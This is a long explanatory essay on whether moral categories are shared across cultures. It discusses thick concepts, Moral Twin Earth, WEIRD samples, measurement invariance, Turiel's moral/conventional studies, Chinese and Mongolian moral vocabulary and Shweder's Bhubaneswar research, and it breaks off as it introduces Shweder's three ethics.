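# Moral concepts across cultures, and whether any one division of values is universal

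## What it would mean for a division of values to be universal

People in every known society praise some conduct and condemn other conduct, and anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied how societies differ in what they praise and condemn. A less familiar question is whether people everywhere sort conduct into the same kinds when they judge it. A moral concept is a way of grouping acts, persons or situations that people use to evaluate them, whether or not their language has one word for the group. English speakers, for example, talk of harm, fairness, honor and consent, and many of them distinguish "moral" matters from matters of taste or etiquette. A community's concepts together make up a carving, a division of possible acts and situations into kinds, and two carvings differ when they put the boundaries in different places. Scholars disagree about whether all human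 communities share one carving, or even part of one. The answer matters to philosophers who ask whether morality has the same subject matter for everyone, and more recently to people who build learning systems that form their own concepts from human data.

Suppose a son pays for his widowed father to live in a care home instead of taking him in, and neighbours judge him in two communities, one steeped in the Confucian classics and one in suburban Ohio. The Confucian neighbours have a word for the duty involved, *xiao*, which translators usually render as "filial piety", while the Ohioans need a phrase, such as "what you owe your parents". The word and the phrase also cover different cases. The *Classic of Filial Piety*, an ancient Chinese text, teaches early on that we receive our bodies from our parents and that filial piety begins with not injuring them, so a man who gets hurt in a pointless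 brawl has failed in *xiao*. Few Ohioans would think he had failed in a duty to his parents. The two communities also connect the duty to different ideas. In the *Classic*, serving one's parents leads to serving one's ruler, which makes a bad son a doubtful official, while the Ohioans are more likely to think of gratitude and to ask what sort of father the man had been. The neighbours may also reach different verdicts, or agree that the son did wrong but disagree about how much it matters.

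Vocabulary, coverage and connections are all signs of which concept people have, though vocabulary is the weakest, since people can group cases without a label. People who share a concept can still differ in the verdicts they reach with it and the weight they give it. Two brothers in the Confucian household may both grant that the care home falls short of *xiao*, while only one of them thinks their father's dementia excuses it. So if a survey finds that most people in one country condemn an act and most people in another excuse it, that finding alone is not evidence of how people in either country classify conduct.

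The separation is not always clean, because *xiao* is a thick concept. Like "cruel" or "honorable", it both describes and evaluates an act, whereas "wrong" conveys almost nothing about what the act was like. Bernard Williams popularized the term in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), and philosophers have argued since then over whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. If it can, an outsider could learn which acts count as *xiao* from a list of neutral features and then add that the locals approve of them. John McDowell thought that an outsider who does not see the evaluative point of such a concept could not reliably apply it to new cases, because that point is all that the known cases have in common. If McDowell is right, a researcher who compares two cultures by listing the acts each word covers will miss why those acts belong on each list.

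### Three hypotheses

According to the universal core hypothesis, some moral categories exist in all cultures with much the same content. The best evidence for it would be a category that has the same boundaries in populations with little common history, including small-scale societies, and that appears when people sort cases freely, without a researcher's labels. A single well-documented society whose members do not group those cases together would count against it. Defenders are often tempted to respond by making the category less specific, which can protect almost any candidate. For example, people in every culture probably believe that some harms are bad, but this does not specify which harms they consider bad.

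The hypothesis of culture-specific categories is that some moral categories exist in certain cultures and are missing, or differently bounded, in others. Henrich's encyclopedia entry *WEIRD* (2024) gives a possible example from research in Iran, a dimension of moral judgment called *Qeirat*, which he glosses as "honor". It did not emerge in a Western sample even when the researchers looked for it. Had they not looked, it might have seemed absent only because nobody had asked about it. The claim that *Qeirat* is culture-specific would fail if outsiders sorted the same cases just as Iranians do and merely lacked the word.

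Constrained variation is the hypothesis that cultures draw on the same dimensions but set the boundaries and weights differently, within limits, much as languages divide the range of colours at different places but not at just any place. If it is true, human communities use only a few of the many conceivable divisions of values. Finding a division that no setting of the proposed dimensions could produce would refute it, and so would finding that communities use every conceivable division. Researchers have to specify the dimensions before they see the data, because the hypothesis can't be refuted if they may add a new dimension for each culture that doesn't fit. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether a culture lacks a dimension or gives it little weight. In the case of *qeirat*, Americans may lack the category, or they may have the dimension and give it a weight near zero. Only the second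 reading predicts that the concern would surface among Americans under suitable conditions.

Different hypotheses could be true of different parts of morality. Harm might belong to a universal core, honor might vary within limits, and a third concept might be purely local.

### Senses of "universal"

The word "universal" is also ambiguous. Calling a division of values universal may mean that all known cultures have it, which is a question for fieldwork. It may instead mean that one can derive the division from problems every society faces, such as raising children, sharing food and restraining violence. The strongest claim is that the division is the right one regardless of human interests, so that even a reasoner with very different needs would be mistaken to divide values differently.

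A category could occur everywhere through common descent or borrowing without being necessary, and a society could fail to find a solution that its problems call for. But the most important mistake to avoid is inferring that a category is privileged because it is found everywhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. *The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009) discusses a 1960s study that measured the effect in 16 societies. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while the effect among the San foragers of the Kalahari was indistinguishable from zero. If the San and everyone else had been as susceptible as the undergraduates, the illusion would be a human universal, but the lines would still be the same length.

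We can settle questions of length with a ruler, but we have nothing comparable for moral questions. This difference does not help anyone infer that a shared division of values is privileged, because they still need an argument beyond the fact that it is shared.

Deriving a division of values from problems that all human societies share does not make it universal beyond humans either. Every society has reason to divide plants into edible and poisonous, and people will die if it draws the line in the wrong place. This division is objective, but it depends on human digestion, so goats would need a different one.

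### Moral Twin Earth: one concept or two?

All three hypotheses assume that one can tell when two communities have the same concept. A thought experiment from the early 1990s, by the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, shows why this is hard. They were arguing against naturalist moral realism, which *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* (Freiman 2014) describes as the view that natural facts entail the moral facts. A naturalist must explain how moral words come to refer to natural properties. Richard Boyd's answer was that "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of the word, much as "water" refers to H2O because H2O is the stuff people have been pointing at. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a short outline of the argument, gives the example that if the property of maximizing happiness regulates our practices of praise and blame, then "right" refers to that property.

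Horgan and Timmons imagine a planet much like ours, Twin Earth, whose inhabitants also use a word "right" to praise, to blame and to decide what to do. A different property regulates their word, such as conformity to certain rules whatever the consequences. An Earthling says it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it is not. On the causal theory, both statements are true because they are about different properties. Philosophers mostly accept this result in the older thought experiment on which this one is based, Hilary Putnam's planet where the lakes hold a liquid other than H2O. The inhabitants' word "water" means something different from ours, so they and we don't contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons argue that the same result is hard to believe for "right", because the two speakers seem to disagree.

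If two communities are really disagreeing when they call different acts wrong, it is natural to say that they share a concept because their words for "wrong" play the same role, guiding action and assigning blame. But sharing a role is a weak requirement. A community whose word for "wrong" covered only whistling after dark would share our concept of wrongness, provided that its members shunned whistlers with enough conviction. By that standard, a universal core is easy to find, but it gives a newcomer no information about which acts to avoid.

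The alternative is to identify a concept by its extension, the set of cases to which a word applies. The speakers then have two different concepts, and the disagreement disappears. Some realists accept this. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* describes critics who hold that the speakers do not really disagree, and who attribute the contrary intuition to details of the case that readers overlook or to readers' epistemic limitations. The paper itself argues that the thought experiment withstands this criticism. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, also defend the intuitions against a critic who tries to debunk them. Others try to save realism with a new semantics or pragmatics of moral language that avoids the problem, a move that *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* lists as standard.

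Identity by extension also causes problems within a single culture. Two Ohioans who disagree about one borderline case of cruelty would, strictly, have different concepts of cruelty, and much ordinary moral argument would be people talking past each other. A looser standard could require only that the extensions mostly overlap, but someone would then have to decide how much overlap is enough, and over which cases.

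Researchers comparing cultures do not need to settle this dispute. They can report role and extension as separate findings, saying that two communities have words with the same role and listing the different cases those words cover. The thought experiment rules out claiming that a concept is universal without saying whether its role or its extension was compared.

### Whom the researchers asked

Much of the evidence on moral concepts comes from psychology, and psychologists have mostly studied people who live near them. In a 2010 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Henrich and colleagues called these people WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cited a count of leading journals in six subfields of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries, which had 12% of the world's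 population. A narrow sample would do limited damage if it were near the middle of the human range, but they made the bolder claim that WEIRD subjects are often at the edge, as the undergraduates were with the Müller-Lyer lines.

Psychologists pay more attention than they used to to whom they study, but their samples have changed less. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) reviewed human-subjects research published in six leading psychology journals in 2024 and found that 59% of samples were American. That share has been falling, but fewer Americans can mean more Britons and Germans. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples from five British journals of 2021 to 2023. Western countries supplied 67.6% of them, Asia 9.9%, and Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together 8.7%. Only 15 samples came from Africa.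 The articles did not state a country for another 13.1%, and Petrutiu and colleagues suspect that many of those were Western too. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* (Awad, 2025) reports that non-Western samples in the journal *Psychological Science* made up 10% of the total in both 2014 and 2017, and 9% in the first three months of 2023. The 2023 figure is based on only 69 samples, but it is consistent with the others.

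This critique weakens any inference from American students to a universal core, but it is not evidence that moral categories are local. Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share a great deal, and they doubt that we can yet tell the shared part from the rest. "Non-WEIRD" people also do not form a single kind. Henrich compares the label to dividing the animals into penguins and non-penguins, which puts cobras with robins. We cannot infer what the Tsimané of the Bolivian Amazon value from a contrast between Americans and Iranians.

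Recruiting more widely does not necessarily solve the problem. Awad notes that highly educated participants in non-Western countries tend to resemble Western ones, so an online survey of English-speaking graduates in Lagos or Mumbai may understate how much cultures differ. If such a study reported a universal core, that core could reflect only the shared influence of university education.

### Whose categories, and whether the scores compare

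Even a perfect sample leaves open whose categories the researcher is using. In the 1950s the linguist Kenneth Pike coined the terms "emic" and "etic", from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Emic categories are the distinctions a community's own members draw and act on, while etic categories are applied from outside by the researcher. *Xiao* is an emic category in the Confucian household, and "attitudes to elder care" on a questionnaire is an etic one. Etic categories make comparison possible, since researchers cannot compare two villages by asking each a different question, but they also limit what a study can find. Psychologists who give a questionnaire with five moral categories to people in forty countries (the moral foundations questionnaires are of this type) may learn how people respond to those five, but will not discover a sixth that nobody wrote items for. Purely emic description has the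 opposite bias, because every community looks unique when each account uses only local terms.

Researchers who use one questionnaire in several countries need to know whether it measures the same thing in each, a property called measurement invariance. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) describes three levels of it, each stricter than the last. Configural invariance requires that the same items belong together in each group, as indicators of the same underlying attitude. Metric invariance also requires that each item be equally sensitive to the attitude in every group, which allows researchers to compare correlations across groups. Scalar invariance adds that people with the same attitude give the same answer on average, whichever group they come from. Researchers can compare average scores only when scalar invariance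 holds.

Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, gives the formula for a group's expected score on an item. For a single underlying attitude it is

$$E(x_i) = \tau_i + \lambda_i \kappa$$

where κ is the group's average level of the attitude, λ is the item's loading (its sensitivity to the attitude) and τ is the intercept, the score expected when the attitude stands at zero. Metric invariance means equal λ across groups, and scalar invariance means equal τ as well.

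Suppose three items measure respect for parents on a seven-point scale, and countries A and B have the same level of respect, κ = 3. Every loading is 1. In country A every intercept is also 1, so each item averages 1 + 3 = 4. In country B the translator used a softer verb for "obey" in the third item, closer to "listen to". People there agree with the item more readily at any level of respect, which raises its intercept to 2.5. Country B's items average 4, 4 and 5.5, for an overall score of 4.5 against 4.0 in country A. A newspaper could report that people in B respect their parents more, even though the whole difference comes from the translation of one verb.

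A test of scalar invariance can catch this error because the third item is out of line with the other two. If everyone in country B tended to answer half a point higher on all three items, the test would not catch it, because scores of 4.5 on every item would look the same as a real difference in respect. So passing the test doesn't prove that the countries differ in respect. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) concludes that psychologists rarely run such tests and report them poorly, and that violations of invariance are frequent.

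Some researchers doubt that non-invariance is so damaging. *Against the Mainstream*, a reply in a dispute over cross-national surveys, argues that non-invariance is an arithmetic artifact of differences between group averages on scales with a fixed top and bottom. If nearly everyone in a country answers 7 out of 7, little variation remains for the items to share, and the loadings shift for that reason alone. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues answer in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of the critics' key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The ceiling effect is a real concern for items that almost everyone endorses, including many moral items. But it doesn't make the comparison of A with B valid, because a translation error produced that gap and no one was near the ceiling.

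A failed test can also be informative. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats measurement invariance as a causal question that bears on the theory of what is being measured, and this approach seems more useful for moral concepts. A scalar failure may come from a single verb. A configural failure, in which items that group together in one country don't group together in another, may mean that the two populations divide the cases differently, though a bad translation can produce the same result. To find out which, researchers have to ask people how they would sort the cases themselves.

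## Whether every language marks off "the moral"

English speakers can say that a school's dress code is only a convention while its ban on beating pupils is a moral matter, and expect to be understood. Scholars usually treat harm, honor and fairness as kinds of moral concern, so if any category is universal, the moral itself should be. To look for this category, some psychologists ask questions that should reveal it without naming it, while others ask which acts people call "immoral" in their own language. The two methods have given different results, even among students in the same city.

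### Turiel's questions

In the 1970s the American psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking children about broken rules. The researcher tells a child that one pupil pulled another's hair, or talked in class without being called on, and asks whether this was wrong and how serious it was. The researcher then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be all right in another school or country. Finally, the child explains what makes the act wrong.

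Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, describe two patterns of answers that Turiel and his followers reported. Children call hair-pulling serious, say it would be wrong elsewhere and even if the teacher allowed it, and explain that it hurts someone or is unfair. Psychologists call this pattern the moral signature. Children consider talking out of turn less serious, and wrong only where a rule forbids it. *Representations of moral violations* gives Turiel's reasoning for the contrast. He holds that the harm is intrinsic to the act, and that because an unprovoked punch in the face hurts in any culture, neither an authority nor a consensus can make it right.

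Researchers found the two patterns of answers in children as young as three and a half, and in places as far apart as the Virgin Islands, Nigeria and Hong Kong. Autistic children also show both patterns, while psychopaths do not. Many psychologists concluded that the answers within each pattern occur together, and that people everywhere apply the moral pattern to harm, injustice and violations of rights and the conventional one to all other offences. Some philosophers also thought the distinction was innate, although Turiel held that children work it out from their dealings with other people.

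Some acts that hurt nobody were exceptions. Poorer respondents in Brazil and the United States judged it a serious moral offence to wash a toilet with the national flag in private. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel treated mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name as moral offences in most respects. The anthropologist Richard Shweder made similar observations in India. Even in the United States, the features of a moral judgment did not always occur together. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that college students judged disgusting breaches of etiquette to be serious and wrong whatever an authority said, but not wrong everywhere.

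### Harmful acts that fail the test

None of these exceptions involved harm, and Kelly and colleagues noticed that this was because of the harms psychologists had asked about. Psychologists had widened the range of people they questioned and the range of harmless offences, but they kept using schoolyard harms, even when the participants were murderers in prison. Kelly and colleagues therefore surveyed 1,635 adults online, most of them American, about harms from adult life. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act in each was OK. In one of the stories, a sergeant threatens and bruises commando trainees during mock interrogations, either against Pentagon orders or with his superiors' approval.

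| Harmful act | "OK" when nobody prohibits it | "OK" when an authority prohibits it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commando trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Participants also judged some acts differently depending on when they took place. Stich, Fessler and Kelly, in *On the Morality of Harm*, return to a pair of stories about an officer who gives a drunken sailor five lashes. About 90% of participants condemned the whipping on a modern American cargo ship, and about 50% accepted it on a ship of 300 years ago, so at least 40% must have condemned the modern whipping and accepted the old one. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11% accepted in Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South.

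The figures in the table are harder to interpret, because a sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is also disobedient, and some participants may have objected only to the disobedience. Stich and colleagues explain that this was partly deliberate. They were testing the claim that any harmful act people consider wrong will get the moral signature, whatever their reason, so they wrote some stories in which people might condemn the act for reasons that had little to do with the harm. The results refute that claim, but they do not show that people who object to the harm itself will drop the objection once an authority gives permission.

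Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza took up this point to defend a revised version of Turiel's view. They proposed that people give the moral signature to a harmful act when they condemn it as an injustice or a violation of rights. For example, a volunteer for commando training might not count as a victim of injustice if the army has authorized the rough treatment he signed up for. When they repeated part of the survey, only 16% of their participants condemned the modern whipping and accepted the old one, compared with 41% in the original data, but the figures for the commando story were identical.

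Stich and colleagues reply that some rights are universal and inalienable, while others are local and can be revoked. A fifteen-year-old in New Zealand, for example, had a right to a driving licence if he passed the test, but parliament could have removed that right by raising the age, and it never applied in India. If the revised view concerns only universal and inalienable rights, it predicts little more than that people will answer consistently with their beliefs, since anyone who believes that no authority can cancel a right should say so when a psychologist asks. The prediction would also hold for harmless acts, so harm would no longer play a special part in it.

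This objection is fair, but researchers can give the revised view more content by asking people separately whether an act is unjust and checking whether their answers predict the moral signature. Even if they do, a shared signature would not guarantee a shared boundary, because communities that disagree about what is unjust will draw the boundary around different acts.

### Which acts people call immoral

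Turiel's participants never had to use the word "moral", and for a long time few researchers asked how people use it or its translations. *Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) reported three studies of this question. In the first, 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing gave examples of what a "really immoral" person does. The Chinese version used the negative of *daode*, the standard translation of "moral". Killing was among the ten most frequent answers in Canada and Australia, but hardly any Chinese student mentioned it. Spitting in the street was a common answer among Chinese students and a rare one among Canadians and Australians.

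Lists of this kind show what comes to mind first, but the second study makes it unlikely that the Beijing students simply thought murder too obvious to write down. Another 480 students read the same 26 acts and labelled each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70% of the students called spitting on a public street immoral, and 42% called killing a person immoral. Among the Westerners, the figures were 11% and 81%. The other 58% of the Beijing students also thought killing was wrong, but they chose the second label.

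In the third study, 443 people in the United States and mainland China labelled the acts in the same way and also rated them on six-point scales for how harmful and how uncivilized they were. Buchtel and colleagues then compared the acts each participant called immoral with those the participant called merely wrong. Americans rated the immoral acts 1.65 points higher on harm and 0.69 points higher on incivility, while Chinese participants rated them 0.36 points higher on harm and 0.84 points higher on incivility. The two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful (a correlation of 0.80), so they differed mainly over which acts the word "immoral" covers.

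The negative form, *bu daode*, seems to be a reasonable translation of "immoral". When Buchtel and colleagues asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong for the Chinese equivalent, 15 wrote *bu daode*, and all 31 students in a second group preferred it to *xie'e*, "evil". The word alone probably doesn't determine how people answer, since Hong Kong students used it differently from Beijing students, with answers that fell between those of Beijing and the West. To explain the differences, Buchtel and colleagues point to the Confucian idea that people form their character through courteous conduct, and to a Chinese tradition of leaving serious crime to the law. Schools may have contributed more recently, since a 2006 policy of China's Ministry of Education lists public morality and civilized behavior together as aims of moral education.

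The results also allow a less dramatic reading. Few English speakers would give killing one's host as an example of rudeness, and many would say that "rude" isn't the best word for it. If *bu daode* works in a similar way, Chinese speakers might still have a separate category, perhaps called *xie'e*, that includes murder and theft but not spitting. Buchtel and colleagues offered *xie'e* only as a rival translation and did not ask which acts it covers.

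Later work makes the comparison with "rude" more precise. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) describe an earlier experiment in which they asked some participants to list immoral acts and others to list uncultured ones. The Americans' two lists were very different, but Chinese speakers listed largely the same acts as *bu daode* and as *bu wenming*, "uncivilized". So whatever other categories Chinese speakers have, this pair of words does not separate morality from manners as the English pair does.

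*Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"* (Berniūnas, 2019) explains that Mongolian had no word for "moral" before the Soviet period. Around the start of that period, translators who needed an equivalent for the European notion combined *yos*, which covers custom, rule and etiquette, with *surtakhuun*, roughly "those things that have been taught". *Yos surtakhuun* is now common in newspapers and children's books.

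Berniūnas asked 95 Mongolians, mostly students, to list acts that were either *yos surtakhuun* or the opposite. Among the 49 who listed bad acts, 33% mentioned disrespect, 16% lying and 12% stealing, and only two mentioned killing. In the earlier experiment with the same method, 82% of 60 Americans listed killing and 78% stealing, while the most frequent answers among 57 Chinese participants were being loud, littering and spitting. The Mongolian lists had only about three items each because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire, so the rarer answers may not mean much. Respect was the main concern in the Mongolian lists but was almost absent from the Chinese ones, so a simple contrast between East and West would misdescribe the data.

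### The same questions without the word

A few years earlier, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) had studied students in Ulan Bator without using the word. In *Are there different moral domains?*, they gave 266 students two short stories each about offences. Ten of the twelve stories covered the five areas that moral foundations theory proposes (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and two described breaches of convention. Students who thought an act wrong were then asked whether it would still be wrong if an authority they respected approved of it, and whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it.

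One story describes a bored man who punches a passing boy for fun. Of the 43 students who read it, 41 thought the act wrong, and 34 of those gave the moral signature by answering yes to both further questions. Turiel would expect this, even though *yos surtakhuun* rarely makes Mongolians think of violence. In another story, a schoolgirl eats noodles with her hands. Of the 41 students who read it, 27 thought this wrong, and 18 of those gave the moral signature, which Turiel would not expect. Two thirds of those who objected to addressing a professor with the informal "you" also gave it.

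The stories about harm and fairness produced the signature significantly more often than the conventional stories. Those about authority, loyalty and purity did not, although with about 40 readers per story the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Berniūnas and colleagues also asked whether each act was harmful and whether it was unfair, which is the kind of check needed to test the revised version of Turiel's view. Judgments of unfairness predicted the signature and judgments of harm did not, which favours the view of Sousa, a co-author of the study. But the correlation was only 0.15, and many students whose responses to an insult to the flag showed the signature saw nothing unfair in the insult.

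A 2019 study by Berniūnas and colleagues repeated the exercise in Shenyang, in northeast China, with 566 participants, most of them students, and avoided the word *daode*. The share who gave the full signature was 91% for killing a squirrel, 87% for spitting, 72% for cheating in an exam and 68% for failing to visit one's parents, a breach of *xiao*. It was only 4% for not having children, so the participants did not endorse every traditional duty. A follower of Turiel could answer that spitting harms others or is unfair to them, and the participants tended to agree that it was unfair, averaging 5.66 on a seven-point scale. They agreed more strongly that it was uncivilized, averaging 6.48. Across all the stories, judgments of incivility best predicted the signature, followed by judgments of harm.

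In both countries, then, the two methods disagree about harm because they measure different things. Collecting examples of *bu daode* shows which acts Chinese speakers group under one label, but not how they judge the acts they leave out. Turiel's questions measure how firmly people condemn each act. They don't show which acts people consider the same kind, since people may condemn two different kinds of act equally, just as a court may impose the same fine for speeding and for fishing without a licence. In the terms of the Twin Earth dispute, the word studies compare extensions, while Turiel's questions test part of a concept's role.

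Both methods also depend on how participants understand the task. In the Mongolian study, students read about a woman cleaning her toilet with the national flag and were asked about a country whose people see nothing wrong with this. Some seem to have pictured a Mongolian doing it abroad instead. Their answers look like universal condemnation, but they may have meant only that Mongolians shouldn't treat the Mongolian flag this way.

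### From a missing word to a missing concept

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka thinks that much of the science of morality takes English concepts for granted. In *Moral sense*, Wierzbicka (2007) observes that Spanish, German and Chinese have no expression like "moral sense", and that British moralists such as Shaftesbury invented the English one. She argues that biologists and psychologists who attribute a moral sense to the whole species are viewing human nature through the English language. In *Right and wrong from philosophy to everyday discourse*, she notes that "right" originally meant "straight", and explores the hypothesis that speakers came to use it more and more as the opposite of "wrong". She has made a similar argument about "fair", a word that German speakers borrowed from English.

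Wierzbicka (2006), in *On folk conceptions of mind*, argues that researchers can compare folk concepts only in a language free of any one culture's assumptions, which rules out English. She proposes the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, a small vocabulary of simple meanings that, according to her and her colleagues, every language can express. It includes "good" and "bad" but not "moral", "right", "wrong" or "fair". A researcher using it can ask whether people think "it is bad if someone does this", but must then explain in equally simple words what would make the badness moral.

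In a 2018 chapter, which Berniūnas quotes, the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that if the distinction between moral and other norms were a basic feature of the human mind, every language would have words for it, as every language has words for "ought", "good" and "bad". Because many languages lack such words, he concludes that morality is the product of "particular, still ill-understood, historical circumstances". People in every society could still learn rules and resent those who break them, even if only some societies set a class of rules apart as moral. Belief in a divine law may be one of those historical circumstances. Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that the Western idea of moral obligation is left over from it.

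The lack of a word for something usually doesn't show that speakers lack the concept. Modern English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, as German has in *übermorgen*, but English speakers easily make appointments for that day. Turiel's youngest participants are an even better counterexample, because three-year-olds show the moral signature although few of them are likely to have ever used the word "moral".

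Machery can reply that this missing word matters more than most. Psychologists consider the distinction basic to social life, so parents, judges and gossips would have reason to mention it every day, and people tend to coin words for things they mention that often. The evidence from three-year-olds doesn't settle the matter either, since American children grow up among adults who have the word and who may scold them differently for hitting and for bad table manners. Evidence that people draw the distinction where their language has not traditionally marked it would count against Machery.

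The studies in Ulan Bator and Shenyang come closest to providing that evidence, and they support each side on a different point. Students there firmly condemn unprovoked violence and cheating, whatever an authority says, so this attitude does not depend on a native word for "moral". But many of them condemn spitting or eating with one's hands in the same way, so there is little sign of the sharp line between morality and convention that Turiel thought everyone draws. Machery believes this line is a historical invention, and on present evidence he is probably right that it is not universal. It does not follow that everything classed as moral is a historical invention too. Berniūnas himself allows that humans may have an evolved sense of fairness, and advises psychologists to call it that instead of a sense of morality.

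Turiel's questions can't show whether people group the acts they condemn, and a list of examples shows only how one word groups them. Cognitive anthropologists avoid both limits with pile sorting, in which people divide a stack of cards naming different acts into whatever groups they like. If Mongolians put punching, theft and murder in one pile and bad table manners in another, they would have something like the English category despite lacking a word for it. If they put theft with murder as crimes, and punching with bad manners as kinds of disrespect, Machery would have much better evidence than the lack of a word.

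## Shweder's three ethics: autonomy, community and divinity

People also reveal how they divide up conduct when they explain why something is wrong. Richard Shweder, the anthropologist whose observations in India did not fit Turiel's account, sorted these explanations into three groups, which he called the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. He thinks cultures differ in how heavily they rely on each. The scheme grew out of a 1987 study by Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, which began a long dispute over whether Hindus and Americans have different ideas of morality or only different beliefs about who gets hurt.

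### Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park

The Hindu participants lived around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, in the eastern Indian state of Orissa (now Odisha). In *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller describe them as adults and children aged five to thirteen, from Brahman and "Untouchable" families, the top and bottom of the caste order. The American participants came from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago.

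After fieldwork in India, Shweder and colleagues drew up a list of 39 offences covering food, dress, forms of address, sleeping arrangements, nepotism, wife beating and funeral rites. Some of the rules mattered only to Hindus, while others, such as not jumping a queue, were familiar to both groups. Participants answered versions of Turiel's questions about each offence and also said whether anyone should stop or punish the offender.

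Both groups condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog and a father who breaks a promise to his son. They disagreed about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the Americans saw nothing wrong in either case, while the Indians considered both serious offences and gave them the moral signature. Conversely, people in Hyde Park condemned a husband who beats his wife for going out without his permission, but many people in Bhubaneswar thought he was entitled to.

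The rankings also differed. People in Bhubaneswar judged many breaches of food and mourning rules more serious than offences that Turiel would class as moral. *The cultural psychology of morality* (Heasman, 2015) reports a lecture in which Shweder made the same point with four cases. A hospital refuses to treat a patient who can't pay, a child sleeps beside his parents until the age of ten, a son has a haircut the day after his father's death, and a widow eats fish. Western liberals tend to rank these in that order, from worst to most trivial, whereas a Hindu may consider it highly immoral for the widow to eat fish.

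Shweder and colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of social convention. Brahman and "Untouchable" adults and children all treated the social practices on the list as universal obligations.

However, not all widows in the region follow the rule. *What an Odia Widow Can Eat* (2020), a personal essay, describes the author's grandmother, a village matriarch who rarely gave up her right to the head of the fish. Other widows go beyond the rule. Marginal Revolution's *Status competition, rural Indian style* (2006) quotes Shweder on widows who compete over who is purest and boast that they won't even enter the house of someone who has eaten meat.

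### Whether the widow hurts anyone

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that people in the two cities judged the widow differently because they held different beliefs about what eating fish would do. Many Hindus in Bhubaneswar believed that fish is a "hot" food that would arouse the widow's sexual appetite and might lead her to take a lover, which would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. They also believed that a son who ate chicken so soon after his father's death would prevent the father's soul from reaching salvation. The Americans believed none of this. In the same way, two parents who agree that it is wrong to poison children will judge a glass of tap water differently if only one of them thinks it contains lead.

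Their second objection concerned the Americans. Turiel had repeatedly found that Americans regard many rules as mere conventions, but Shweder's American participants did so much less often. If the questions made everyone sound stricter, different questions might have shown that people in Bhubaneswar also regard some rules as conventions.

Shweder did not deny that his informants held these beliefs, some of which he had reported himself. He had chosen the cases to show that rules about food and dress often have moral force. He also accepted that any rational moral code must include some principle of harm and some principle of justice, but he thought these principles settle very little until a culture has decided who counts as a person, what counts as an injury, and whether to begin from rights or from duties. The widow's offence depends on the idea that a marriage continues after the husband's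 death and that she still owes him her devotion, an idea an American could not acquire just by learning more facts about fish.

The two sides are partly talking about different beliefs. Whether fish increases sexual desire is an ordinary factual question, and someone could change their mind about it without needing a new concept of harm. Whether a widow can wrong a dead man is much harder to separate from morality. Americans have a similar dispute about abortion. When Turiel and two colleagues interviewed American students about it for a 1991 monograph, many opponents appealed to the harm done to the unborn child. People on both sides can accept the same embryology and still disagree about whether there is a victim. Turiel's reply succeeds if the widow's case is like the tap water. If it is more like abortion, the two communities may share the word "harm" but apply it to different cases.

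Researchers could separate the readings by asking people in Bhubaneswar to suppose that fish has no effect on desire and that the husband's spirit is never offended. Turiel would expect most of them to stop condemning the widow, while Shweder would expect many to continue. But participants may find it hard to set aside their beliefs about spirits. Researchers could also look for related rules that the belief about hot food does not explain. A widow who avoids a house where someone else has eaten meat is unlikely to be worried about her own desire, so purity seems to matter to her for other reasons.

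In Turiel's 1991 interviews, many students also said that incest would be wrong in any country and whatever the law said, but they typically justified this by appealing to what is normal or natural, to religion or to custom, and not to harm, justice or rights. These judgments counted as moral by the tests in Turiel's questions, but the reasons students gave did not fit his definition of morality. He and his colleagues reserved the word "moral" for clearer cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets as a choice of terminology. If researchers may make that choice whenever people condemn a harmless act, no interview in Bhubaneswar could count as evidence against the definition.

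### Three families of reasons

Shweder then studied how people explained their judgments. With Nancy Much, Mahapatra and Lawrence Park, he went back to the Bhubaneswar interviews, coded the themes people mentioned, such as duty, harm or pollution, and looked for themes that tended to occur together. In *The "Big Three" of Morality* (1997), they described three clusters of themes and connected each one with an idea of what a person is.

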